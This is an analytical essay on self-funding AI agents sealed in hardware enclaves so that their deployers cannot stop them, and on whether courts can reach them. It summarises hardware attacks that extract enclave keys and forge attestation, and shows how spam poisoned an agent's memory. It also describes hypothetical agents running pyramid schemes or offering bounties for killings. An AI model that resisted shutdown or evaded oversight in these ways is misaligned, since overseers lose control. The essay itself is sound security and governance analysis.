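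An owner can ordinarily stop an agent by no longer paying its bills, but this doesn't work if the agent earns its own rent. Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) calls the system entirely self-sustaining, but only one of the fourteen agents survived, so this describes the aim better than the result. Phala does not give the rent, so it is hard to tell how long the survivor's money would have lasted. The rent also went to the company whose founder had launched the agents, so the deployers could earn something from them without a wallet key.

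### What decided which agents survived

The $500,000 threshold was meant to reward agents with good strategies, but Hu and Rong found that fashion mattered more. Speculators bought heavily into the tokens of Adam and Eve almost as soon as they appeared, before either program had had much chance to show how well it performed.

Traders known as "snipers", both people and bots, harmed the agents by watching the public wallets that paid for each child's launch and buying most of the new token in the same block of transactions. The developers responded by splitting the money across seven trial launches and keeping the one the snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this looked like a planned swindle. A later version launched candidates at random times, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published a token's address only once its early buyers looked genuine.

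Strangers could also influence what the agents wrote. The program stored every reply and mention in its memory and used them to compose later posts, so anyone with an X account could add to that memory, even though the enclave kept the developers out of it. Hecklers who repeated an insult often enough could get the agent to repeat it. A builder of Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that adversaries had spammed the agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it behaved as though it owned that token.

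Hu and Rong give most weight to a disagreement between Adam and Eve, which started with identical settings. When a developer suggested adding features proposed by the community to their children, Adam's account posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its line, while Eve's account welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the two agents' separate experiences, and caution that neither had any real intent. Even that attribution is uncertain, because a language model's output is partly random. The same model with the same memory can answer yes one time and no the next, so we can't tell from one pair of posts whether the difference came from experience or chance. Tong, rather than the agents, turned the posts into policy, in a memo that gave Adam's descendants a harsh regime with no protection from snipers and Eve's a gentler one that accepted human proposals.

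### Could the developers stop a Spore.fun agent?

Hu and Rong reported in a case study of Spore.fun that its developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. The next year, in *Sovereign Agents*, they wrote that even the deployer cannot unilaterally control or terminate agents on Spore.fun and similar platforms after launch, which contradicts the case study.

The Spore.fun builder whom Hu and colleagues interviewed described a more limited switch. If an agent's market value fell for two weeks, its "health score" caused the server to stop running it. The project may have had two switches, or these may be two descriptions of one. The difference matters if a profitable agent does harm, such as publishing lies about somebody. A switch that depended on the token's price would leave the agent running while the price rose, but developers with a switch they could use at will could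 shut it down the same day.

The project's own documents suggest the same, though they do not settle the matter. Tong's launch text and a case page by Phala both describe failed agents destroying themselves, and neither mentions a switch for the developers. But according to both, the agents ran on servers that Phala supplied. Phala's network includes machines that other people operate, so the company may not have been able to unplug every one itself. Still, if the server stopped running an agent whenever the agent's score fell, there was already a way to stop it that did not depend on its own choices.

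The claim that deployers could not control the agents is also doubtful. The developers wrote each of the defences against snipers, and Hu and Rong say these patches were crucial to later generations' survival. The developers may have changed only the software for new launches and left running agents alone, but rewriting the rules of reproduction between generations still gave them a good deal of control over later agents.

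A deployer with a working off-switch might obey an order to shut down an agent and still have trouble proving it. A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to show that an agent has shut down irreversibly and will not start again elsewhere.

### Who approves the next version?

Freysa's published design ties the wallet to one run of one program. But most developers want to fix bugs, and any fix changes the program's hash. They need a way to let a new version keep the old wallet without letting just any program claim it.

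The usual solution is a key-management service, which often runs in its own enclave. The service holds a master secret and computes each agent's keys from it. When an agent starts, it sends the service its attestation certificate. The service compares the hash in the certificate with a list of approved versions and, if it finds a match, supplies the keys. This lets the agent keep its accounts when it moves to a new machine or version.

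Who controls the agent now depends on who can add a hash to that list. The Spore.fun builder said his company's service offered three arrangements: a single key, a multisig, or rules set by a DAO. In a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), people typically vote with tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out the result.

If a single key controls approval, its holder can approve any program, so a deployer who holds that key is barely locked out.

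A multisig requires a set number of people to sign. If three of five must sign, any three can approve a version of the agent that gives them its wallet, or block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues that such a group could co-sign an agent's upgrades or freeze it if necessary.

A token vote nominally spreads the decision among more people, but votes can be bought and many holders don't vote. If holders of a tenth of the tokens take part and a simple majority decides, anyone with slightly more than five percent of the supply can win. According to Chaffer and colleagues, Spore.fun let token holders vote on the character and purpose of new agents if they staked tokens. Phala's *FHE-Powered AI-FI with Mind Network* warned that attackers could use the public record of votes to manipulate the outcome, and proposed a form of encryption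 that can process votes without revealing them. That would stop people from timing their votes by watching others, but a rich buyer could still acquire a majority.

An agent described as ownerless may therefore be controlled by three people, or by a few large investors who have never met. A certificate for the current version does not identify them, so anyone relying on the agent also needs to know the rules for approving the next version. Whether the people in control are liable for what the agent does is a separate question.

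Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey considered a more traditional arrangement, placing Truth Terminal's assets in a charitable trust whose trustees would guide the agent's development. Trustees would do some of the same work as a multisig group, but they would have legal duties, and a court could identify and locate them.

### What the builders want, and what worries them

Hu and colleagues' thirteen interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, and eight of their ten recordings came from a 2025 Ethereum conference. Besides fear of theft and distrust of companies, the builders mentioned convenience. One interviewee said that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out a policy without anyone waking at three in the morning to sign a transaction. Others liked that they could check on a public ledger whether an agent had voted and paid as promised.

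Some had great faith in machines. One developer said "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do", although language models can deceive people. Not everyone at the conference wanted to hand over control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel, which is nearly the opposite of locking deployers out.

Interviewees worried about poisoned memories, about agents that could raise money and persuade people at the same time, and about harmful posts that nobody could delete. Several noted that punishment has no effect on a program. One compared giving an agent irreversible powers to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

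Hu and colleagues conclude that a deployer cannot shut down an agent once it is on infrastructure of this kind, and they list the absence of a kill switch as the default. Yet three of their interviewees said that people could disable agents by withdrawing services the agents needed. A game developer said that most current agents fail when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. Another developer, discussing a coin that outsiders had launched, said that his team controlled whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This is a developer's understanding of the law, not a ruling, but it shows that at least one team thought its ability to turn the agent off could make it liable, even for a coin it had not issued.

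The sample is too small and too closely connected to show how common any of these views are. The researchers emailed known developers and asked them to suggest others, which tends to keep a sample within one circle of acquaintances. The evidence on Spore.fun comes from an even smaller circle, since the case study also relied on interviews with its developers and on data from Phala. Anyone can check the blockchain records, but readers depend largely on the builders for information about the design and the kill switch.

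### How many agents are really sealed?

Phala Network put the value of AI agent tokens at more than $13 billion in early 2025, but an agent can have a valuable token without running in an enclave, so the figure is little help in judging how far agents lock out their deployers. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* found that even popular trading agents often did not fully specify how they created and stored their keys. Where projects did explain, Oasis says, they commonly gave the agent a temporary key with limits set by the user, which leaves the user in charge. Oasis sells enclave-based computing and so has an interest in criticizing the alternatives, but readers can easily check its claim against a project's documentation.

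ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, lets anyone register an agent. Its design includes three registries: one for identities, one for reviews and one for independent checks, such as enclave certificates. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the entries on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks on any of them. The standard's records therefore could not show how many agents used attestation.

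Most of the 173,473 registered agents found did not appear to work. Only roughly 12,000, or 7 percent, had both a valid description and at least one declared service. The share was 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. Declaring a service does not prove that anyone uses it. Reviews could not replace certificates, because faking or ruining an agent's reputation typically cost less than six cents.

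Under this standard, agents advertised as "trustless" also have a recorded holder. Each registration is a token that its holder can sell or give away, and the agent's payment address is the holder's own until someone changes it. On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the registered agents. Some of those wallets belonged to platforms that registered agents in bulk and passed them on. A wallet address does not show whether a person or a sealed program has the key.

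## How hard the hardware seal is to break

The lock-outs described so far all depend on nobody being able to get an agent's keys out of its enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, describes the boundary around an enclave as "a cryptographic perimeter enforced by silicon". The cryptography is stronger than the silicon. A thief who wanted to spend from an Ethereum wallet without its key would have to break the signature scheme that protects every wallet on the network. Getting the key out of an enclave may take only a flaw in one model of chip, or physical access to the machine and some second-hand electronics. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, and in 2026 two other researchers did it on an older AMD processor with software alone.

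### Who has to behave

According to Asad and colleagues, a user of AMD's enclaves still has to trust that AMD kept its root keys secret, built no back door into the chip, and wrote its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's security functions) without exploitable mistakes. The user also has to trust that the program inside the enclave is sound and that whoever houses the machine will not tamper with the hardware while it runs. The term "cryptographically enforced" is therefore partly inaccurate, since much of the enforcement depends on people and manufactured parts.

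In a commercial data centre, the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. AMD's design protects against the company's software but relies on its technicians not to tamper with the memory modules. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that this is rarely a problem for an ordinary business, which has a contract with its cloud provider and can sue if something goes wrong. It is a much bigger problem if an agent's deployer keeps the machine in a spare room and can get at the memory modules directly.

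### Devices that fit between the memory and the board

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, which sits in ordinary modules outside the chip. The three physical attacks published in 2025 all used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can record or redirect what passes through.

Current server chips encrypt deterministically. According to Sakurai (2026) in *TEE Anchor*, identical data at the same physical address produces identical ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. Someone who records the encrypted data can therefore tell when a value recurs, and can sometimes identify it by comparing it with known values. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) in *TEE.fail*, it came with the move to servers, when Intel wanted to increase the protected memory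 from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The module redirects memory addresses while the machine is running, so that the processor gives access to protected memory. On Intel's SGX, the researchers could read and write that memory in plaintext, and they extracted a key used for attestation. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they bypassed attestation entirely. Both manufacturers had added a start-up check after an earlier attack called BadRAM, but the module starts redirecting addresses only after that check. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, confirms that Battering RAM defeats the newer firmware defences.

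WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device it uses costs under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The researchers said in a statement in The Hacker News (2025) that the machine was in "fully trusted status", so a person checking its certificates would have seen nothing wrong.

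Among Intel processors, both attacks applied only to third-generation Xeons with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5. Earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 and consider it within a hobbyist's reach. The attacker must also modify the machine's operating system, which its owner can do. The researchers tested fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also covers fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

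On a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that authenticates its certificates, which let them sign certificates for programs that were not running in any enclave. They also read a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's processor, they extracted ECDSA signing keys from a program inside a sealed virtual machine. This result bears most directly on an agent's wallet, because Ethereum wallets use ECDSA signatures.

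### An attack with software alone

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full administrative control of the machine and its firmware, but no additional device.

Each of these processors contains a root secret from which it derives the key that signs its certificates. AMD wanted to prevent a machine with old, flawed firmware from passing for an updated one, so the chip hashes the secret repeatedly, and more times for older firmware. In simplified form:

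secret for version n − 1 = hash(secret for version n)

A hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, so someone who breaks into version 5 can work out the secrets for versions 4 and below, but not for version 6. This protection fails if the attacker gets the root secret at the top of the chain, because they can compute every other secret from it. Shen and Qin obtained the root secret and could then forge certificates for any firmware version.

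AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. That is not very reassuring, because the flaw is in code permanently built into the chip. AMD's protection against it was to let outsiders check the firmware version in the certificate, but an attacker with the root secret can fake that version. A cautious checker would therefore have to reject Milan processors altogether, though Shen and Qin do not show that later generations have the same problem. AMD has issued updates for several other recent software attacks, but the updates only help if the checker rejects certificates from machines that lack them.

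| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Equipment | Secrets read | Attestation defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access | About $50 | Protected memory, including an attestation key on Intel | Yes, on both |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Yes |
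| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation and application keys on Intel; signing keys on AMD | Forged on Intel |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Administrative control, including firmware | None | The chip's root attestation secret | Forged for any firmware version |

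### The makers' answer

Neither manufacturer treats TEE.fail as a fault in its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and it told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of current processors with an update.

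Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the manufacturers were right to exclude them. This is fair, since neither company promised to protect a machine from someone with physical access to it. But many blockchain projects accept any machine with a valid certificate, wherever it is, because they do not want to trust its operator. They offer their users a guarantee that the chip makers decline to give. Before TEE.fail, Rezabek and colleagues (2025) warned in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that users would have to trust the machine's location, especially where enclaves might protect millions of dollars.

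New hardware may help eventually. Intel (2026) describes a mode of TDX with cryptographic integrity, which is generally meant to detect altered memory. That should make attacks like Battering RAM harder, but WireTap and TEE.fail worked by reading memory without altering it. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### When the deployer owns the machine

A lock-out is weakest when the deployer is also the host, because the deployer then has physical possession of the machine, controls its operating system and can take as long as necessary. These are the conditions for every attack in the table.

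Such a deployer may be able to get the agent's keys in two ways. The first is to read them from the agent's own machine. The second is possible if the agent gets its keys from a key-management service. The deployer could forge a certificate for the approved program and request the keys from the service, which would release them if it checked only the program and the signature. The deployer would not need access to the agent's machine, because a key taken from another processor of the right kind could sign the forgery. This second method would not work against an agent like Freysa, whose wallet key never leaves the enclave that created it.

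Chuang and colleagues report that they could break the guarantees of every application relying on Dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE used. They published their results almost a year after TEE_HEE's week of exclusive control, and there is no sign that TEE_HEE's makers tried a similar attack. But TEE_HEE's certificate could not show whether anyone had tampered with the hardware.

Freysa's developers would find it harder to break in, because Amazon has the hardware. They would need help from Amazon or someone inside it. A deployer who rents hardware from a large, unrelated company is more convincingly locked out than one who owns the server.

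The temptation may also grow after launch. Equipment costing $1,000 is a poor investment if the wallet contains $200, but aiPool's took in millions.

### A certificate for an agent that is not locked

Someone who can forge certificates can make an agent look sealed without sealing it. For example, a founder could run a program on an ordinary server and keep a copy of its wallet key. The founder could then publish a forged certificate for a well-known, carefully written agent, with the wallet's address in it. The certificate would pass all the usual checks, and buyers would send money to that address. The founder could then empty the wallet and blame the agent.

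The forgery would help this founder attract buyers and later make it seem that no human could have moved the money. Chuang and colleagues have already demonstrated the technical part. They ran two applications without enclave protection and still passed the checks for Intel's enclaves and Nvidia's protected graphics processors. They passed the Nvidia check by presenting a certificate from a different computer.

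No published case appears to involve a forged certificate for an AI agent, but this is weak evidence that none exist, since a good forgery would look genuine. The attacks also hurt honest deployers, who are locked out of their agents but can no longer prove it with a certificate alone.

Forged certificates can be traced to the chip whose attestation key was stolen because, as Sakurai explains, the manufacturer ties each key to a particular chip's identifier. An investigator could then ask who bought the chip and where it is now. If it were in the founder's flat, the claim that nobody controlled the agent would be much harder to believe.

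### Vouching for the building

Flashbots notes that an ordinary certificate looks the same whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage. One solution is for the data centre to sign a statement that the chip with a certain identifier belongs to it. The checker then compares this identifier with the one in the agent's attestation evidence. With this check, someone who has stolen a key from a machine in a garage cannot use it to impersonate a chip in the data centre.

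Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a statement that names a machine's owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a draft format for these statements, which name the owner preferably by an internet domain. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds only a few milliseconds to each check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register. Its members verify a machine's location by methods that include inspecting it in person, and a majority must approve each addition.

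Flashbots has a stake in the subject because it developed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a more demanding scheme that also checks the host's software, but it is frank about the limits. A dishonest provider could sell a machine without withdrawing its endorsement of it, or attack the machine itself. A stolen server could keep producing valid certificates until its endorsement expired or someone revoked it. With Intel's tool, endorsements last five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short.

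The checker also has to decide which certificate issuers to trust. Any organisation can issue certificates under TEE Anchor, so a deployer could register a company and use it to certify a server kept at home. A certificate is valuable only if its issuer is independent of the deployer and has a reputation to lose. When a cloud provider issues the certificate, Flashbots says, it becomes "a named, accountable participant". The most convincing evidence that a deployer is locked out therefore names a company that holds the machine, even though the agent supposedly has nobody behind it.

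### Splitting the key

Another defence is to split the key among several machines, so that breaking into one does not expose it. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* describes a version in which the machines sign without ever assembling the key, and an attacker who breaks into some of them gets nothing useful as long as a majority stays secure.

Giving each machine a full copy of the key makes the key easier to steal. Secret's validators, the computers that run its network, all shared one master key, so Chuang and colleagues had to break into only one of them. Suppose an agent uses five machines, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being broken into. If each holds a full copy, the chance that an attacker gets the key is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the key is split into five shares and signing requires three, the chance that an attacker gets enough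 shares to sign is about 0.9 percent.

That calculation assumes the five machines are independent. If the deployer owns all of them, splitting the key does not lock the deployer out. If they all use the same flawed processor, someone who can break one can probably break the others, though they would still need to get access to each. The shares need to be with different hosts who are unwilling to collude, preferably on different makes of chip.

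### What an expert could recover from a seized machine

A court might obtain the machine and ask an expert to recover the agent's keys. The expert would have physical access and control of the operating system, as the researchers did. But technicians ordinarily have to switch a server off before they can fit a device between its memory and the board. Cutting the power, whether to fit the device or to seize the server, would destroy any key held only in working memory. A deployer who had fitted the device before launching the agent would avoid this problem, and so might recover keys that the court's expert could not.

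The expert's chances improve if the agent can get its keys back after a restart, from encrypted storage or a key-management service. On a third-generation Xeon running SGX, Battering RAM's results suggest that the expert could read passwords and access tokens as well as wallet keys. The published results for newer Intel machines are narrower. Intel says TEE.fail builds a dictionary of "low entropy" data, meaning data with few possible values. A long random password has far too many possible values for this to work. A wallet key might still leak while the agent was signing a transaction, as signing keys did on AMD's Zen 5. But that test used OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and an agent with different signing software might leak less or nothing. If the key was split among several hosts, seizing one machine would not be enough to recover it.

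No published work appears to report anyone recovering a sealed AI agent's wallet. The researchers who attacked this kind of hardware chose their targets and could try again after a failure, whereas a court's expert may have one machine and one chance. The expert would also have to alter the operating system, and the other side could object that this had changed the evidence. If the expert failed, the deployer might still have been able to get the key, through better access or by taking it earlier. Even a successful extraction would prove only that someone with the machine could get the key, not that the deployer ever did.

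## The argument that an agent without an owner escapes the law

Suppose the hardware holds, and nobody can get an agent's keys out of its enclave. Some writers conclude that courts can then do little about the agent, because most remedies are orders to a person and no person can carry them out. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. A legal remedy works by addressing a person. A court tells somebody to pay, act or stop, or punishes somebody for what they did.
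2. This works only if the court can identify that person and the person can change what the system does.
3. A lock-out takes away the deployer's ability to change it.
4. An anonymous launch hides who the deployer is.

If all four premises are true, remedies aimed at an agent's owner fail whenever someone has locked the agent, launched it anonymously, or both. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

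### The two gaps

The fullest version comes from Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* They call the ordinary way of governing "normative address", in which an authority communicates a rule to someone who can understand and obey it. The term covers more than punishment. A licence, a safety test before release and a duty to build privacy into a product all work by telling some developer or company what to do. According to Hu and Rong, all of these depend on four conditions:

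- identifiability: there is a person or organisation to address;
- detectability: the authorities can tell whether anyone has broken the rule;
- jurisdiction: some public body has legitimate power over the person;
- responsiveness: the person can understand the rule and comply with it, and complying would change what the system does.

They argue that decentralised AI, which runs on blockchains, volunteers' computers and similar infrastructure, undermines all four. Someone can launch an agent under a pseudonym. An enclave hides the agent's workings even from the machine's administrator. Activity can move to a more permissive country, as Bitcoin mining did after China's ban in 2021. And a deployer who wants to cooperate may be unable to alter the agent.

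Moving abroad is an old problem and has little to do with enclaves. Detection is also easier than it sounds, since an enclave hides what an agent computes but not what it posts or pays, and a cheated buyer can usually see both. The argument therefore rests mainly on identity and control. Hu and Rong call the loss of identity an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible person. They call the loss of control an incapacitation gap, where the responsible person is known but acting against that person does not change or stop the system.

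Either gap can occur without the other. An agent launched under a pseudonym has an accountability gap even if its deployer could switch it off. Tornado Cash, a program that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, has an incapacitation gap because it kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison. Hu and Rong think either gap is enough to defeat normative address.

In *Sovereign Agents*, published three months earlier, Hu and Rong had used "accountability gap" more loosely, for responsibility spread among designers, infrastructure providers and people with money in the system. That is nearly the opposite problem, because the victim has somebody to sue. The difficulty is that a court has to work out the shares of several possible defendants, which is slow and expensive.

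### Agents with money of their own

Cryptocurrency strengthens the argument because it lets an agent keep money where no bank can block it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent starts a pyramid scheme using a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. The contract would be very difficult to remove, so it could keep taking money from new victims after the agent had stopped.

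Marino and Juels describe three dangers. "Autonomy" means that what an agent does on a blockchain is hard to stop or reverse. "Anonymity" means that an address on the ledger does not show who is behind it, or whether anyone is. "Automaticity" means that a smart contract pays as soon as someone meets its conditions, so strangers can work for an agent without having to trust it. They extend their example to an agent that bets on the deaths of politicians and then offers a bounty for killing them.

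The real incidents they list are less sinister. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency. Both agents lost money in ways that are hard to reverse, but neither case shows an agent escaping a court.

Marino and Juels also concede several limits to this argument. Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money often involves an exchange, and many exchanges must verify their customers' identities. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can often freeze them. A careful user can avoid these controls by choosing a lax exchange or hiding the trail of transactions, but an agent that keeps its money in an ordinary stablecoin is not beyond control. The victims of the pyramid scheme could also sue the human operator who gave the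 agent a reckless instruction, if they could identify that person.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) treats the same facts as a reason to build a separate economy for agents. Xu argues that nobody can sue an agent, make it testify or fine it in any meaningful way, so agents should trade through smart contracts that hold the payment until the seller proves the work is done. An agent could also pledge its reputation as collateral and lose it by defaulting.

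This might work for a computing job whose result a program can check. It would not help buyers who believed an agent's lies about a token, because the contract would deliver the token as agreed. It also would not help someone the agent had defamed, because that person never agreed to any contract. Reputation is poor collateral too if an agent can start again under a new address. Xiong and colleagues found that faking a reputation typically cost a few cents.

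### A lock-out does not hide the deployer

An enclave that locks deployers out of an agent does not conceal who they are, though lock-outs and anonymity are easily confused. TEE_HEE's makers announced their agent in the name of their own organisations, and Marvin Tong presented Spore.fun under his own name. aiPool's founder used a nickname, but could have done so with an ordinary wallet.

Lock-outs could still indirectly make anonymous launches more profitable, because buyers who no longer fear that the seller will run off with their money have less reason to care who the seller is. aiPool fits this explanation, but one sale during a craze is weak evidence.

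An owner can also disappear after launch. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent "feral" if it keeps running after its owner has died, lost the keys or, if an organisation, fallen apart. They offer this as speculative design, so it is not evidence that such agents are common. An owner who dies usually leaves an estate, which can pay claims at least until the heirs divide it.

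### How much control the deployer loses

The premise that a lock-out removes control is only partly true of the agents built so far. TEE_HEE's makers could unplug it, aiPool's developers could replace its program, and Spore.fun's developers reportedly had a kill switch.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* ranks agents by their independence. A Level 1 agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts, money and computer, and the sponsor can easily stop it. A Level 2 agent earns enough to cover its own costs but remains tied to one hosting provider. A Level 3 agent persists by copying itself, and a Level 4 agent can also modify itself as conditions change.

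The claim that nobody can stop an agent applies to Levels 3 and 4. At Level 2, the deployer may be unable to stop the agent, but the hosting company can still switch off the machine. We cannot infer an agent's level from the fact that its deployer is locked out, because a sealed program may run on one server or on hundreds.

### Paying does not require a password

Even a complete lock-out matters only if the remedy depends on control over the agent. A deployer who can no longer stop the agent can still pay for the harm it causes, just as someone who pushes a boulder down a hill can pay for the damage. The deployer also had full control when they wrote the program, chose its instructions and decided to give up the keys.

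Hu and Rong assume the opposite in their definition of responsiveness, under which addressing a person succeeds only if it changes the running system. That is a fair test for an order to stop but the wrong one for compensation, because a victim who has been repaid may not mind that the agent is still running.

They also argue that deterrence fails, because imprisoning a developer does not affect software that is already running. But deterrence is largely about people who have not yet acted, and the threat of prison might still discourage the next developer from launching such a program.

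### Other people may be able to act

The premise that remedies address a person is true in the sense that someone has to carry them out, but that person need not be the owner. A hosting company can turn off a server, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a balance, without the deployer's help.

A claimant can also sue an asset itself, such as a ship, in an action *in rem*. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the asset, including people who were not parties to the case, but the asset does not become a legal person.

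*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* instead argues that maritime law personifies the ship so that there is always a defendant, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, the court can have it sold to pay the claim. The paper suggests giving ownerless agents a similar status, so that a court could seize their money or "arrest" their software.

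The disagreement affects whether legislatures need to act. If a court can proceed against a thing without treating it as a person, it does not need a new legal status for agents before it can seize what they hold. It still needs someone who can take control of the asset, which is harder with an Ethereum wallet than with a ship, because a ship eventually has to come into port.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents draw. A lock-out defeats an order that only the deployer could carry out and that requires control over the agent that the deployer no longer has. Other remedies may also fail, but for different reasons, such as because the deployer has no money or nobody can open the wallet.

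### A company with human owners and AI managers

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to ensure that there is always a defendant. An A-corp is a company that humans own and AI runs. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on public record.

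Each A-corp would have a cryptographic key, and the law would treat anything done with that key as the company's act. The AI in charge could issue more limited credentials to other programs, such as one allowing purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with the company could check these credentials against a public register.

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to connect an agent's actions to a human ("thin" identity) and to distinguish one agent from another ("thick" identity). The second is difficult when a program can copy itself, divide a task among the copies and delete them a minute later. Their design avoids having to decide which copies count as one agent, because any program that uses the company's key acts for the company, and the company pays if the program does wrong. AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have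 reason to be careful about which programs they let use the key.

The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. If an A-corp with $100,000 caused $500,000 of harm, $400,000 of that harm could go uncompensated. A court might make the owners pay the rest if they had given the company too little capital or used it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues add that someone who negligently or deliberately created a harmful AI could not use the company as a defence. This liability comes from how the person made the AI, so it does not depend on whether they can still control it.

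They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has not chosen to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a deal. They argue that the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and might make businesses that fail to check registration share the liability. An unregistered agent would be "unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power from legitimate sellers.

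Hu and Rong reply that an A-corp closes the accountability gap but not the incapacitation gap, because penalising its owners would not stop an agent that runs in enclaves on a decentralised network. They also fear the owners would become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the nearest human who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

Their reply is right about stopping the agent, but it understates how much the A-corp helps victims. Many victims mainly want their money back, and for them a solvent defendant is a large improvement. The more serious difficulty is seizing the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues say that the law can confiscate whatever an A-corp holds in its own name, which is plausible for a bank account. But if the company's wealth is in ether and only an enclave has the key, a court may know which company owns the ether and still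 be unable to move it.

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its assets for any harm its agents cause, but victims would first have to find out which company's agents had harmed them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short article by Arbel and colleagues, criticises the bill for leaving out registers, keys and the disclosure of owners.

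The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least let the state see them and reach their assets. This is a good answer to the worry about secrecy, but it is less convincing about power, since a properly registered company can still become too powerful.

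### Rules that the network enforces

Hu and Rong would prefer to build rules into the infrastructure. For example, a blockchain could make a forbidden payment fail instead of leaving a court to punish whoever sent it. The rule would then work like a barrier down the middle of a road, which, unlike a speed limit, constrains even drivers who don't know the law.

They give two examples, both Ethereum standards. ERC-8004, with its registries of agents, is meant to address the accountability gap. ERC-8183 is meant to address the incapacitation gap. It holds the payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work, and developers can add conditions, such as a minimum reputation for the agent before a job is funded.

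An agent can ignore ERC-8004 and send ether from an ordinary address, so Hu and Rong's claim that the standard makes unidentified action impossible is too strong. Registration also does not reveal which human, if any, is behind the agent. Hu and Rong acknowledge that both standards govern only the agents that use them, and that agents might move to a more permissive blockchain.

A harder problem is who has the right to make such rules. A building code that requires fire exits gets its authority from a legislature that voters can replace, but nobody elected the companies that make secure chips or the developers who maintain a blockchain. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions. The rules need a legitimate source of authority, people must be able to challenge and revise them, the public must be able to understand them, and no group may use them to dominate others.

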